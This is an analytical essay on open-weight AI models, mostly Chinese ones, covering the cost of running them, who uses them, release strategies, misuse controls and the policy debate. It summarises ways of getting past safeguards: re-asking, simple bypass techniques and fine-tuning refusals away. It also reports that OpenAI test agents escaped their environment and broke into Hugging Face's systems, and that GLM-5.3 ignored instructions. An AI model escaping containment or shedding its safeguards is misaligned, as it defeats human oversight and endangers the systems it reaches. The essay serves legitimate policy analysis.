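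Downloading a model's weights also doesn't provide the chips to run it, or the developer's next model, but skilled users can improve the model they have by training it further. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) puts the cost of turning DeepSeek's V3 into the reasoning model R1 at less than $300,000, about a twentieth of what DeepSeek spent on V3's training run. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, which raised its score on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%.

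Emirati and Russian developers have done something similar with Qwen. But Z.ai had to build a huge number of practice tasks for its model. A team that only fine-tunes will also eventually need a better base model, which it must either train itself or wait for a Chinese company to publish.

### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot trained it to work with most of its weights stored at only 4 bits each, or half a byte:

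2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

K3 doesn't fit on a standard server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which has about 1.13 terabytes of fast memory (8 × 141 gigabytes). The cloud company Hyperstack measured the actual file at 1.56 terabytes, which is larger than a 4-bit estimate because parts of the model use more than 4 bits.

Two H200 servers are enough to run Moonshot AI's K3, as one user showed in a deployment report on the company's page for the model. The 16 chips took 13 minutes to load K3 and then generated about 17 tokens a second for a single user. With 54 requests at once, they generated 147 tokens a second in total. The remaining memory could hold about 309,000 tokens of text, less than a third of the million that K3 can handle in principle. A single server with eight of the newer B300 chips also has room for the model and should run it faster.

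These are minimum set-ups. Nvidia lists one with 32 H200s, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for serving the model efficiently.

Smaller models need far less hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3, yet the two tied on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in August 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion. The table assumes 4-bit weights for all three models, a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, and a purchase price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. The purchase price comes from *System requirements?*, a forum post about the H100, so it is only a rough guide.

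| Model | Weights at 4 bits | H200s needed | Buying the chips | Renting for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.4–1.56 TB | 16 | $400,000–640,000 | $23,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.38 TB | 4 | $100,000–160,000 | $5,800 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.16 TB | 2 | $50,000–80,000 | $2,900 |

Storing a model's weights at 4 bits each usually makes it somewhat less accurate if the developer didn't train it that way. At 8 bits, GLM-5.3 would need about 0.75 terabytes of memory, which still fits in one H200 server.

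### Who can afford it

Any state, including North Korea, can afford this, and so can many criminal groups. A hacking group would probably choose GLM-5.3 over K3, because it is cheaper to run and did much better on ExploitBench.

Renting removes almost all of the upfront cost. Sixteen chips rent for about $770 a day at the assumed rate, and a group might need them for only a few days. The November 2026 rule on remote access barely affects this kind of use. It lets an unlicensed data centre provide Russian companies with about 760 H100e, too few to train a frontier model but enough to run 47 copies of K3.

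Most users would save money by paying someone else to run the model. At the speed given in the deployment report, two rented H200 servers would generate about 12.7 million tokens a day for roughly $60 per million, while Moonshot charges $15. A larger and busier installation would cost less per token. The main reason to pay more at this scale is that a company running the model can see what its customers ask and can close their accounts.

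One group can get access to a model cheaply, but running it for a whole country takes far more chips. If Russia used its entire stock of about 15,000 H100e for K3, it could run around 600 copies on 24 H100s each. At 54 simultaneous requests per copy, that would serve about 34,000 people at a time, far too few for the whole economy.

### Who uses Chinese models

The best-documented users are American companies. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an Airbnb assistant built on Qwen runs on servers in the United States and handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Fortune (2026) adds that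 Anysphere used a Kimi model to help build Cursor's Composer 2 coding agent, and that the American developer Thinking Machines used another to produce early training data.

Low price is a large part of the appeal of openly released Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to a letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The letter also concludes that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

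They compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison works for hidden flaws, since a buyer can't inspect 2.8 trillion parameters for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. It works less well for dependence, because Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers, and the House Homeland Security Committee itself estimates that replacing a model would take months. A company that uses Qwen depends on Alibaba mostly for new versions.

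Evidence on other governments is thinner and more mixed. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen after using American open-weight models for earlier versions. India's technology minister said in January 2025 that the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Australia and Taiwan have banned DeepSeek from government systems, and some American government departments have too, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. Much of the worry about DeepSeek concerns its app, which sends data to China. A government can avoid that problem and still use the models by running the weights itself.

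Chinese groups also use open-weight models released abroad. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted Meta's Llama for military use. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop the researchers.

### Why Chinese companies publish weights, and why some hold them back

Publishing weights makes sense for a company that is short of chips. Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3, so other companies have helped to spread it by running it on their hardware. Foreign customers who wouldn't send data to a Chinese server may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own servers. Hugging Face describes how Chinese developers share their engineering methods, which saves each of them from using scarce compute on problems that another has already solved. DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 persuaded some Chinese companies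 that had kept their models closed to start releasing them openly.

The Chinese government encourages open release. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. These statements are good evidence of what Beijing hopes for, but they don't show that Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes weights for that reason, because commercial reasons are enough to explain the releases.

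Developers also have a strong commercial reason to withhold a model's weights. A day after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, a dozen competitors were selling it too. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so it can earn more from a strong model that customers can rent only from Alibaba. It had followed the same policy before, keeping Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while publishing many smaller Qwen models.

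Other companies try to combine open and closed release. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and K3's licence requires large resellers to negotiate terms.

Beijing could also stop supplying new models to other countries, and it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced ones. Governments that built on earlier versions would keep them but would gradually fall behind.

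### What a developer can't do after release

The developer of a closed model can deal with misuse by monitoring requests, running a second program that blocks dangerous ones, banning customers and, as a last resort, withdrawing the model. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It closed the hackers' accounts and warned the victims.

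None of this works on a copy that someone runs privately. The only remaining protection is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and it is weak. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Someone who downloads a model can also train the refusals away, which the House chairmen say costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

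Accidental faults are permanent in the same way. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai can publish a better version, but it can't make users replace the copies they already have.

How much harm this does depends on what the models can do. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack its simulated company network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the Claude models used for comparison. An attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts doesn't need a reliable model. However, UK AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders,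 so success there will overstate how well the models would do against a well-run bank.

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that such models are already useful to criminals, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of open weights, because the attacker could have rented the same model from DeepSeek.

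### Moonshot's attempt to remove a skill

A developer that can't control a model after release can try to leave out dangerous skills beforehand. The most prominent attempt so far is Moonshot's effort to cut hacking skills from K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also trained a version without the cuts and tested both on exploiting real software flaws.

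| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, and UK AISI later found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. Such cuts also achieve little if a competitor releases a similar model without them, and anyone who wanted the missing skill could download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher.

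The timing of the cuts probably also limited their effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could only affect the added training and left in place whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

Hacking may also be an unusually hard skill to remove, because finding a flaw in a program is much like ordinary debugging. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them rose much more than the company intended.

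Biology looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats before training small models from scratch. The models did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered text, and they still lacked the missing knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. However, they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on a model the size of K3.

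### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open release point to research that needs access to the weights, including some of UK AISI's safety work. Developers could instead give access only to approved researchers, which would be safer. But then a company would choose who examines its product, and researchers in countries without a frontier developer would probably be among the last to get access.

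The argument about defence is harder to settle. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. A hospital or small government that doesn't qualify can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own systems, and Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, so defenders have to find and fix them all, and it matters a great deal whether they get a capable model first. In the five months before GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If Z.ai had released an equivalent model first, attackers could have started looking at the same time as defenders.

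Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, but by only two weeks, to run tests and strengthen safeguards. That is enough time to warn people, but most organisations need longer to find and patch their security flaws.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so he has a commercial reason to say this. A few weeks before his warning, OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, the kind of accident that keeping weights private doesn't prevent. The evidence in July was also less alarming, since K3 had done poorly on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro have since made Brockman's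 warning look more reasonable.

Supporters also argue that open weights keep a handful of companies and two governments from controlling who can use advanced AI. This is largely true, and it is why the models appeal to countries such as the UAE and India. But open weights don't spread power evenly, because whoever has the most chips can run the most copies of a model. The United States and China would therefore still gain more from K3 than anyone else.

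Limits would be difficult to enforce. If Washington banned American companies from publishing strong models, users would turn to Chinese ones, and few American politicians seem to want that. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure but also recommend an American open-weight programme, so their objection is to who publishes the weights.

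The case for limits on open release is strongest for biological weapons, where defence is harder and one successful attack could kill a great many people. It is weaker for hacking, although a delay of several months would still be useful. Either limit would need Beijing's cooperation, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open models.
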